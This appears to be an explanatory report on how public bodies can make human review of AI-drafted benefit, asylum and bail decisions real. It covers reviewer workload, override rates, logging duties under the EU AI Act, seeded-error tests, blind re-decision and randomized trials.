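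Reviewers can also lose competence. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to oversee. New officials who have only corrected drafts may never acquire the skill. The office could have each of them decide some files without the system, but this would take time from reviewing other cases.

### Four minutes a case

Suppose the benefits office has 12 reviewers, each with seven hours a day for review, and 1,260 AI-drafted decisions to issue every day.

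12 × 7 × 60 = 5,040 minutes a day

5,040 ÷ 1,260 = 4 minutes a case

If reading a file and deciding the case takes 25 minutes, the office can fully review about 200 cases a day (5,040 minutes ÷ 25), or 16 per cent. Even conscientious reviewers would not have time to fully review the rest.

Even four minutes is optimistic, because correcting an error takes longer than approving a draft. If the AI is wrong in a tenth of the cases, and the reviewers somehow recognise all 126 and spend 25 minutes on each, they would have 100 seconds left for each of the other 1,134. Faster reading wouldn't close the gap. If a tool cut the time for a full review by 32 per cent, the saving Home Office caseworkers reported for transcripts, the office could still fully review only about 300 cases, or 24 per cent.

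The office therefore has to choose:

| Choice | Reviewers needed | Result each day |
|---|---|---|
| Decide fewer cases | 12 | About 200 fully reviewed decisions, and about 1,060 more people in the queue |
| Hire more staff | 75 | All 1,260 cases fully reviewed |
| Fully review only refusals and cuts, if these are 30 per cent of cases | 23 | 378 cases fully reviewed, and 882 favourable results unchecked |
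| Keep the staff and admit that the rest are automated | 12 | About 200 fully reviewed decisions and about 1,060 solely automated ones |

Delay does less harm to someone like Castell, who keeps her allowance while she waits, than to a new applicant with no income. An office could therefore take longer over terminations and put more reviewers on new claims. If it reviews only unfavourable results, it has to count awards that are too low as unfavourable. Otherwise, a claimant who receives half of what she is due would appear in the figures as a success.

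Admitting that most decisions are automated is more honest than collecting signatures, but it has legal consequences. The office would owe the people affected the safeguards for solely automated decisions, including human intervention on request. If one in 20 of the 1,060 people affected each day asked for it, the office would have 53 more full reviews a day, about a quarter of its capacity. It might also have no legal ground for automating decisions that use health information, and would then have to hire staff or decide fewer cases.

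A one-minute look at every remaining file would reduce the number of full reviews from about 200 to about 157, and few officials could find a missing fact in a minute. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak spots or concentrate on borderline grades. Some, however, chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a reason for the office to choose the files itself. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these approaches, so they don't show which one catches the most errors.

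### Targets and penalties that reward agreement

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, because the employees in theory had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong notice, but their managers wanted volume.

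Smaller differences in effort can have the same effect. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. They also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

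The Home Office sees the tool differently. In a statement quoted by the ICO, it said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. Both accounts can be true, because an official with no target for agreement may still have many cases to get through, and agreeing is faster. Neither account includes acceptance figures, so the size of this effect is unknown. Privacy International, which campaigns against such tools, complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025, as it describes in *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

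The benefits office could avoid the problem by asking for the same explanation whether the official agrees or disagrees with the system, and by not counting closed files in her appraisal. It should not reward disagreement instead, because a reviewer with a quota of corrections would have to find errors in sound decisions. Sterz and colleagues also mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

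### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An office that meets these conditions still has to decide whether officials assess a case before or after they see the AI's output. The official could read Castell's transcript, record that Castell needs help on five days a week, and only then see the AI's figure of two. The difference would prompt her to look again, and she would already have her own view to defend.

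Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case before they decide partly counters anchoring, though people accept the system less readily. The EDPS says that in some AI-assisted radiology, clinicians are encouraged to make an initial judgement before consulting the AI. This design has better evidence behind it than any other arrangement discussed here, but that evidence comes from outside adjudication.

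The design fails if the official forms her provisional view from the AI's summary, because the omission that produced the AI's score would then affect her view too, even if she hasn't seen the score. She could also enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's, or defend a mistaken first answer out of pride. Because she has to read each file properly, the office can use this design for only about 200 of its 1,260 cases.

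### Reasons for agreement as well as change

If officials must give reasons only when they override the AI, some will accept its output to avoid the work. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain herself can make a reviewer more attentive, but that if she must file a report to override an output, she may leave a wrong one in place. They present both effects as plausible but did not measure them. According to Privacy International, lawyers who represent migrants say that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving reasons.

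Reviewers would soon fill a free-text box with "I agree with the assessment", and an AI system could write something longer and equally empty. The office would learn more by asking reviewers to name the finding that decides the case and the page that supports it. But if each answer took two minutes, 1,260 of them would take half the reviewers' day, halving the time for reading unless the office added staff or reduced the number of cases.

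### A second reviewer for high-stakes cases

The EDPS describes two versions of the four-eyes principle. In the sequential version, a second official confirms or challenges the first one's decision. In the parallel version, two officials decide without knowing each other's answer, so neither decision can influence the other.

The parallel version is safer only if the two officials work from the original file. If each missed 30 per cent of errors and their mistakes were independent, only 9 per cent of errors would get past both. But if both read the same summary and neither opens the transcript, they could both miss every error caused by something the summary left out.

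Requiring a second signature can also make the first signatory feel less responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two overseers, they identified a risk that sharing responsibility would leave neither person feeling responsible. The benefits office would have to say who makes the finding and what happens when the two disagree. A rule that an allowance stops only if both agree would protect people like Castell, but it would also let more people keep money they aren't entitled to.

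Double review of 40 terminations a day would take an extra 1,000 minutes, a fifth of the office's capacity. This may be worthwhile when a mistake would deprive someone of her income, but it is hardly worthwhile for a change of address.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when a claimant's circumstances are unclear, for example when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also warns that many systems can't detect when a case is beyond their capabilities, and that a system which does detect uncertainty may continue unless someone has built in a way to hand the case over to a person.

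Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives an explicit rule for when the system hands a case to a person. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If Castell's set contains only "continue", the decision goes ahead. If it contains both "continue" and "stop", an official chooses. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people and a system together were more accurate on certain tasks when people could choose only from the set.

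The 95 per cent figure is an average over cases similar to those used to calibrate the system. At 1,260 cases a day, about 63 sets would leave out the right answer, and nobody would look at a case if the only answer in its set was wrong. Calibration also needs past cases with known correct answers, which may not exist for a disputed question such as what counts as "help".

Routing by confidence can also miss omissions. If the system scores Castell from "manages alone on good days", it may be very confident and wrong. The office should therefore send some cases to review regardless of the system's confidence, such as those involving a condition that varies from day to day, an interview through an interpreter or a missing medical report. Routing does help reviewers stay attentive, because those who receive the difficult files come across errors more often.

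### Letting the claimant correct the summary

Claimants can correct their summaries before the decision, as the parties do in the AAA-ICDR's construction arbitrations. The office would send Castell the summary and give her a week to answer. This takes less staff time than any other way of catching a missing fact, because claimants, who know the facts, do the checking and staff deal mainly with the summaries that claimants correct.

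But Castell may not know which facts matter, unlike a builder who has counted her own days of delay. She might read "manages alone on good days", agree that this is true and send the form back. The letter should state the rule and ask her how many days a week she needs help. Some claimants will be too ill to reply, unable to read the language well or afraid that a correction will look like a changed story, so the office can't treat silence as agreement.

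The EDPS recommends collecting feedback from affected people, but gives no trial results on whether corrections made before a decision improve it. The arbitration service doesn't settle this either, because its parties are businesses with money at stake. In a benefits office, such corrections make most sense as an addition to the official's own reading of the file.

### Checkpoints for an agent

An official who reviews only an AI agent's finished work will probably miss information it left out early on, because the summary, score and letter all leave it out too. If she splits her four minutes between checks after each of five steps (collecting the documents, summarising, scoring, drafting and scheduling the end of the payment), she has only 48 seconds per check.

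Two checkpoints would do more good than five. The first belongs between the summary and the score, where the official can compare the summary with the transcript before a score or recommendation can influence her, and can include Castell's corrections. She should also see a list of the documents the agent used, because even a perfect summary of an incomplete file would leave out the sister's statement.

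The second checkpoint should come before anything leaves the office or changes Castell's position. At this point the official decides whether the rule is met, with the file and her earlier finding in front of her. Gaube and colleagues point out that when a warning sign appears far from where the failure occurs, overseers need a clear way to connect the two. The letter should therefore link each finding to the summary and from there to the transcript, so that the official can trace a strange sentence in the letter back to its source.

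A correction at either checkpoint has to cancel everything the agent built on the error. If the official changes "two days" to "five days", the agent should redo the score and the draft. The office also needs to keep the earlier versions, or nobody will be able to tell where the mistake began.

These checkpoints assume the steps happen in a known order. Systems of many interacting agents may not work that way, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that such systems may need limits built in before deployment. The benefits office could deny the agent access to the payment system, so that it can propose ending an allowance but cannot end it. The office could also leave several weeks between the letter and the last payment, and continue paying if Castell objects.

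## What records can show about oversight

The benefits office could introduce all these checks and still be unable to show an inspector that its officials carry them out. Irene Castell's signed decision letter would look the same whether or not an official had done the checks, so the evidence has to come from records made while the officials worked.

### What to log

An outsider can reconstruct a review if the office records the following for every case:

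- the version of the AI model and the prompt, meaning the instructions that the office gave it;
- the documents the system received, which would reveal that the sister's statement was missing;
- the output exactly as it appeared on the official's screen, including any warning;
- which documents the official opened, in what order and for how long;
- any provisional view she entered before she saw the output;
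- every edit to the draft, and who made it;
- the final decision, who took it and when, and whether she had the authority to change the result;
- her reasons, in her own words.

The office has to save the output when the model produces it, because running the model again later may not reproduce it. A language model can answer the same prompt differently, and the provider may have withdrawn that version. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act, treats logging as deficient if the entries aren't linked to the system's version, or if staff make them by hand or for only a sample of cases.

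A good review of Castell's file might leave this log:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Official opens the interview transcript |
| 10:16 | Official enters a provisional finding: help needed on five days a week, page 6 |
| 10:17 | System displays its summary and its figure of two days |
| 10:18 | Official reopens the transcript at page 6 |
| 10:21 | Official changes two days to five, and the system recalculates the score |
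| 10:23 | Official opens the doctor's note |
| 10:27 | Official signs the decision to continue the allowance and gives reasons |

An inspector can tell from these entries that the official formed her own view first and went back to the evidence when the AI disagreed. A simpler log might contain only the AI's output, the time and the word "amended".

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) explains why a bare log can't establish whether a person was able to intervene. The record has to show that she had the authority and enough time to do so. If an official approved a letter at 5.58 p.m. and it went out at six, those two times don't show whether she could have stopped it. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't help, because an unaltered record can still lack this information. Janssen argues this from examples and has planned an experiment in which three expert panels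 work from records that vary in detail, but has not yet reported results.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when a decision comes from several AI agents, no single log captures all of it. One agent might log Castell's summary and another her score, while the case-management software records what the official opened. An inspector can join these logs only if they share a case number and the systems' clocks agree. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, under which logs of an agent's security-critical actions should include who approved the action, when, and with what result.

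### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months, under Article 19. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, as the online guide *record keeping* explains. These requirements and the Act's oversight duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits and asylum cases.

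None of these articles expressly requires the office to record how an official reviewed Castell's file. Article 12 requires the names of the people who verified a result, but only for remote biometric identification. *Agentic process evidence* stresses that logging is a separate duty from the human oversight in Article 14. The AI system's log may not even show whether the official opened a transcript, because that happens in the office's case-management software.

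*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with the law where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes recording each oversight checkpoint, each transfer of authority and who owned the final decision. Such a log would be better evidence of oversight, but the Act's text gives little support for requiring it, since the legislators asked for reviewers' names in only one kind of system. *ComplianceAtlas* also goes further than Article 12 by listing the operator's identity as a mandatory field.

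*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging partly to comply with Article 12. Its developers could trace what the AI had done, but the log identified only the organisation using the system, not the person who oversaw the result.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring a record of the review itself. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human took part, and the GDPR requires them to show that they comply with it. The official's provisional finding and the list of documents she opened would help an office show this.

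Six months may be too short for this evidence to be useful. If Castell appeals after five months and the hearing is after ten, the office may already have deleted the log. An office whose appeals usually take that long could hardly argue that six months suits the system's purpose. It should keep the log at least until the deadline for appeal has passed and any appeal has ended.

### Standards still in draft

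Technical standards could turn these duties into specific requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including logging and human oversight. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

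In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure to speed up work on the standards. If the consultation on a draft, called the enquiry, has a positive outcome, they can skip the final vote, in which case they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standard on quality management as published by July 2026 and those on logging and human oversight as still in development.

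CEN's draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026. Its listed publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties begin. The draft refers to an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which ISO lists as in the final steps before publication. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act.

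The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the AI system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. This concerns the system's behaviour, and human reviewers appear in the draft's headings only in the part on biometric identification. The draft's retention rule could still help people in Castell's position, because where a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its source.

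The German standards body, DIN (2026), gave the public until 7 October 2026 to comment on a separate draft on human oversight. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft covers retrospective review, overload and tests for automation bias, and treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. If logs recorded these separately, an inspector could tell whether an official ignored the score, changed it, or restored a payment after the system had stopped it.

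### What the override rate leaves open

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, is easy to calculate from a log and easy to misread. It depends on three quantities that the log does not contain. Let q be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct) and f the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change). Then:

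override rate = qc + (1 − q)f

The residual error, meaning the share of final decisions that are wrong, consists of the errors that reviewers missed and the errors that they introduced:

residual error = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)f

Three offices that each decide 1,000 cases can have the same override rate and very different results:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 20 | 200 | 20 |
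| Wrong outputs corrected | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 0 | 180 | 40 |

In office A, the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and reviewers catch every error (q = 2%, c = 100%, f = 0). In office B, the AI is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and reviewers catch a tenth of the errors (q = 20%, c = 10%, f = 0), which leaves 18 per cent of decisions wrong. Office C would make half as many mistakes if it sent out the AI's results unreviewed.

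The formulas assume that changing a wrong output always corrects it. An official anchored on the AI's figure may change it and still be wrong, so the actual residual error can be higher than the formulas give.

A minimum override rate would push office A's reviewers to change correct results and would give the regulator no information about office B. But the override rate is informative when combined with an independent estimate of the AI's error rate (q), because the catch rate (c) can't be higher than the override rate divided by q. Polish job centre staff changed 0.58 per cent of jobseekers' profiles. If the algorithm was wrong about just 5 per cent of people, staff corrected at most 12 per cent of its errors (0.58 ÷ 5), and at least 4.4 per cent of the final profiles were wrong. An office can estimate q from blind re-decisions, in which qualified people decide a sample of files without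 seeing the AI's output. It can estimate c from seeded cases, which contain known errors.

A change in the rate over time is also ambiguous. If it falls from 4 to 2 per cent, the provider may have improved the model or the reviewers may have become less careful. A sudden fall on the day of a model update suggests that the update caused it, while a slow decline under the same version suggests a change in the reviewers or the cases.

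### When the time is too short

Review times can show that a reviewer could not have considered a case properly. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. According to the internal documents it cited, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged requests where the test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, and a former Cigna doctor described signing off refusals 50 at a time.

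Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software merely matched codes and used no AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review came after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But a patient could still be left with the bill, and Cigna's response does not explain how a doctor could consider someone's medical records in 1.2 seconds. If a code mismatch was enough to settle a claim, the doctor added nothing to the decision.

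An inspector has to find out what the recorded times measure. An official might read ten files in the morning and sign them all at noon, so the signatures would be a second apart even though the official had done hours of proper work. Averages can also mislead. An office could average four minutes a case by spending four minutes on every file, or by spending one minute on each of nine files and 31 minutes on the tenth.

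Long review times are weak evidence that an official read the files, because a file can stay open while she is away from her desk. Regulators can detect crude padding by adding up the logged times. If a log shows 120 files open for ten minutes each during an eight-hour day, the total is 20 hours, so the official cannot have been reading each file for as long as it was open.

The list of documents an official opened is often better evidence of review than the number of minutes she spent. If she never saw Castell's transcript, on screen or on paper, she could not have learned from it that Castell needs help five days a week. Records can therefore rule out a proper review, but they can't establish one by themselves, because an official who scrolled through every page without paying attention may leave the same log as one who weighed each page.

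### Edits and differences between reviewers

The share of text changed is a poor measure of how thoroughly an official reviewed a letter. Changing "two" to "five" and "stop" to "continue" in a 400-word letter alters half a per cent of the text and saves Castell's income, while rewriting half the letter in a friendlier tone may leave the mistaken finding in place. The office should count changes to findings, amounts and outcomes separately from changes of wording. Even then, an official may have thoroughly reviewed a letter and left it unchanged because the draft was right, or because they had corrected the summary before the system wrote the letter.

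If an office assigns files at random, differences between reviewers' override rates can show whether a claimant's result depends on who received the file. Suppose one official overrides 20 of 1,000 outputs and a colleague overrides 80 of 1,000. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so the result probably does depend on the reviewer. With 1 of 50 and 4 of 50, the percentages would be the same but the gap could easily be luck. Even a large gap may be harmless if the office sends difficult files to its most experienced staff. The log can't show which official is closer to the right answer. Uniform rates don't prove that the reviews are good either, because reviewers who approve everything all have an override rate of zero.

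Breaking overrides down by outcome shows which way reviewers correct the system. If reviewers change 5 per cent of proposed refusals and almost no proposed awards, the AI may be too strict, or reviewers may be reading only the refusals. The list of documents opened can help show which, since officials who rarely open the file before approving an award are not checking awards.

Comparing override rates between groups of claimants also requires care, because two groups can have the same override rate but different rates of wrong decisions. Suppose the AI is wrong about 10 per cent of claimants who used an interpreter and 5 per cent of those who did not. Officials correct half of the errors in interpreted cases and all of the errors in the others, and never change a correct result. The override rate is 5 per cent for both groups, but 5 per cent of claimants who used an interpreter receive a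 wrong decision, compared with none of the others.

Unequal override rates don't prove prejudice, because reviewers may be correcting errors that the AI makes more often about one group. The Kentucky bail records revealed more because Albright could compare Black and white defendants with similar risk scores. A benefits office can make such comparisons only if it has reliable data about its claimants and enough cases in each group.

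### Gaming, surveillance and secrecy

Staff who know what the log measures can improve their figures without improving their work. They can leave files open, change a few words in each letter or override results in minor cases. This is more likely if managers use the figures in appraisals or publish a target. An inspector should use unusual figures to choose files for closer examination, and compare several indicators that are hard to fake together. Some entries also take almost as much effort to fake as to make honestly. For example, an official who has to name the page that supports her finding must look for that page, unless the AI has already supplied the reference.

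Officials may also object that a log of every document they open is workplace surveillance. *Engaged AI Governance* notes that identifying individual overseers in the company's log could conflict with data privacy. The benefits office can reduce the intrusion by recording which documents an official opened but not her keystrokes, webcam images or other computer use. It can also replace names with codes that only auditors can match to people, although in an office with three reviewers everyone will still guess whose code is whose. The log can also protect staff. If managers blame an official for a wrong decision, she could use it to show that they gave her four minutes for the case.

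Judges have a stronger objection to such logs, because their deliberations are confidential. American courts rarely allow a losing party to question a decision-maker about her reasoning. A log showing that a judge spent an hour on one side's evidence and two minutes on the other's would invite the same questions. A record of her provisional view is even more sensitive, because if she changed her mind for good reasons, the losing party could still use the change to challenge her decision. Courts could keep individual logs confidential and publish only totals, such as how often judges opened the evidence before opening an AI-written draft. A judicial body could examine particular logs after a serious complaint, but the public would then have to trust judges to check other judges. A benefits official has a weaker claim to secrecy, because her agency has to justify its decisions.

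An AI system may also write the reasons the official is supposed to give in her own words. She could paste them from the draft or ask another chatbot to rephrase them. The office's software can record whether she typed or pasted the text, but not whether she copied it from her phone. The order of events is better evidence of her own judgment than the style of the reasons, because she may have decided first and then asked for help with the wording. If she entered a finding such as "five days, page 6" before the system displayed its answer, she did not take it from that answer, but she could have taken it from a chatbot the office does not log.

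## Testing reviewers with known errors and fresh decisions

The benefits office's logs show the override rate, but not the AI's error rate or the reviewers' catch rate, and without those nobody can work out how many wrong decisions the office issues. To estimate them, an inspector can check a random sample of the AI's outputs, put files with known errors into the reviewers' queue, have other officials decide the same files afresh, or withhold the AI's output in some cases and compare the results.

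### Sampling the AI's outputs

To estimate the AI's error rate, the inspector lists every output from, say, the past month and draws files at random. For each file, a specialist reads the original transcript and notes the facts that matter under the rule. She then opens the AI's summary and marks it against criteria the inspector fixed beforehand. She reads the transcript first because the summary could influence what she looks for in it.

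Home Office specialists checked 203 AI-written asylum summaries and failed 45 of them, or 22 per cent. For a random sample of that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 28 per cent. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many summaries.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which files were picked. Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", which doesn't necessarily mean the files were chosen at random, and says the Home Office refused to explain how it tests the tools. The 22 per cent figure is too high for summaries in general if the specialists mostly picked summaries that looked odd, and probably too low if they mostly picked short, simple interviews. Checking 2,000 files chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct any such bias.

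The marking also adds uncertainty. The second review lowered the estimate by seven percentage points, to 15 per cent, about as much as sampling error could change it.

Sampling the AI's summaries shows how often they are faulty, but not how often caseworkers correct them. If caseworkers correct nearly every faulty summary, a failure rate of 22 per cent does little harm to claimants.

### Seeding known errors

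A seeded case is a test file with a known error, placed among a reviewer's ordinary work. The inspector could run the test like this:

1. Take a closed case whose correct result nobody disputes, and change the names and other identifying details.
2. Add an error of a kind that sampling has shown the AI makes. In a file like Irene Castell's, the tester deletes the number of good days from the summary, then has the system produce the score and letter from the altered summary. Otherwise the score might still reflect the missing fact, and a reviewer could notice the mismatch without opening the transcript.
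3. Block the file's release, so that no letter or payment can leave the office whatever the reviewer decides.
4. Send the file to a reviewer through the normal queue.
5. Record whether she corrected the error, then withdraw the file and tell her about the test.

Suppose reviewers catch 33 of 60 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 42 to 67 per cent. Even at the top of that range, reviewers would still miss about a third of such errors.

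If reviewers miss the known error in all 30 files, their true catch rate could still be above zero. The "rule of three", a common shortcut, puts the upper bound at about 10 per cent by dividing three by the number of files. Reviewers who caught a tenth of the errors would miss all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). A test with 30 files can therefore show that a review step catches almost nothing, but it is too small to distinguish a good review step from a mediocre one.

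Sixty files are also far too few to judge individuals, because each of the office's 12 reviewers gets only five. If every reviewer had the same true catch rate of 55 per cent, there would still be a 20 per cent chance that at least one of them missed all five, and a manager might then discipline someone who was no worse than the others.

The result applies only to the kinds of error in the test files, so reviewers who catch every invented medical report may still miss omitted numbers.

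### Adding correct files

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error, so the test also needs files in which the AI was right. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 6 of 60 correct files, a false override rate of 10 per cent. Combined with the catch rate of 55 per cent, this gives very different results depending on how good the AI is:

| AI outputs that are wrong | Errors that reviewers miss | Errors that reviewers introduce | Final decisions that are wrong |
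|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| 5% | 2.25% | 9.5% | 11.75% |

With the weaker AI, review slightly reduces the number of wrong decisions. With the better one, the same reviewers more than double it.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with spotting a signal among noise, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from her readiness to object. The usual measure of ability is:

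d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For 55 and 10 per cent, d′ is about 1.4. A more suspicious reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors but wrongly changes 29 per cent of correct files has the same d′. She objects on weaker evidence but is no better at telling faulty files from correct ones. If the office tells its staff to be more careful and the catch rate rises, the inspector should check whether d′ has risen too.

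Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied this approach to human oversight in a 2024 paper on detecting inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. No published study appears to have tried it on reviewers in a working benefits office, asylum office or court. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), by a group that includes Langer and Baum, reports three months of action research, in which researchers try to improve a practice while studying it. It covers how to design interfaces for oversight, not how many errors legal reviewers catch.

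### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airports have tested staff with planted threats for decades. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), if the screener doesn't respond within a set time, she gets a message saying that she missed a projected image. She also gets a message when she spots one, or when she raises an alarm and the software had projected nothing.

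The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of artificial signals for radar operators and industrial inspectors. In the UK, threat image projection in cabin baggage screening is now part of the regulated national aviation security programme, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

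Researchers have used the data to find out when screeners perform badly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. No comparable limit applies to officials who approve AI-drafted decisions all day.

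It is less certain that projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons. There are good reasons to expect this, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, and projection makes them less rare. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. QinetiQ lists better vigilance and motivation among the benefits, but it supplies the service to the UK programme. Real bombs are so rare in baggage that an airport can hardly measure whether it now finds more.

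The method would be harder to use in a benefits office. A screener inspects a bag in seconds, so she can see many projected images in a year without losing much time, but a full review of Castell's file takes 25 minutes. The right result in a benefits case is also sometimes open to argument, while no one disputes whether the software projected a gun.

### Deciding the same files afresh

Seeded cases show whether reviewers notice planted errors, while blind re-decision shows how strongly the AI's output influences them in real cases. For blind re-decision, the inspector draws 200 finished files at random, removes the AI's summary, score and draft along with the reviewer's decision, and gives each file to a qualified official who has not seen it before. She then compares the new decision and the original one with the AI's output.

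Suppose the original reviewers agreed with the AI in 97 per cent of the files after seeing its output, and fresh deciders reached the AI's result in 81 per cent without seeing it. The 16-point gap measures how much seeing the output increased agreement with the AI. In a sample of 200, chance could move the gap by about six points in either direction.

The two groups must differ only in whether they saw the AI's output. If the reviewers had four minutes per file and the fresh deciders have 25, part of the gap between their decisions may come from the extra time. The inspector could separate the two effects by giving a third group 25 minutes per file and the AI's output.

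A large pull can be good if the AI saved reviewers from mistakes they would have made alone. To find out, the inspector needs a reference panel, such as three experienced officials who decide the disputed files separately, without knowing which answer came from the AI. In this example, the fresh deciders differed from the AI in 38 files. If the panel agrees with the AI in 30 of them, the AI's output mostly improved decisions. If it agrees with the fresh deciders in 30, most reviewers who followed the AI gave up a correct answer or never looked for one.

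The panel should also decide some files on which everybody agreed, because the AI and the fresh decider can make the same mistake, for example when an incomplete file misleads them both.

Re-deciding 200 files at 25 minutes each takes 5,000 minutes, almost exactly one day's work for all 12 reviewers. If the panel's three members each decide the 38 disputed files and 40 others, that takes another 5,850 minutes. An office could find time for this once or twice a year, but not every week.

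### Withholding the output at random

The most direct way to measure the AI's influence is to withhold its output in some live cases. A computer or a fixed rule selects those cases at random, and officials decide them from the original file. The inspector then compares the results with cases in which officials saw the output. The child protection trial that found fewer child injuries used this design, as did a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin.

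In Dane County, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the arrested person on a "signature bond" (a written promise to return) or to require a cash deposit. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

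In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew which number came next. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

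The court assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the first year. The judge ordered signature bonds at almost the same rate with the printout (705 of 948 cases) as without it (705 of 943).

The printout did have some influence on the judge's decisions in these cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that her decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 per cent of cases without the printout and 52 per cent with it. When the tool recommended release, she imposed cash bail in 15 per cent of cases without the printout and 11 per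 cent with it. These two effects cancelled out in the totals, so an inspector who compared only the overall rates of cash bail would have missed them.

The trial also examined whether the judge decided better. Nobody can observe how people who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the *difference* in mistakes between the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and about the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. If the judge releases 500 people who stay out of trouble in one group and 480 in the other, she must have required cash bail from about 20 more such people in the second group.

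Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. They also estimated that following the tool automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring cash bail from too many people who would not have committed a crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but it dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

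The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues found signs that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. They call this evidence suggestive, and only 400 of the 1,891 cases involved women. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

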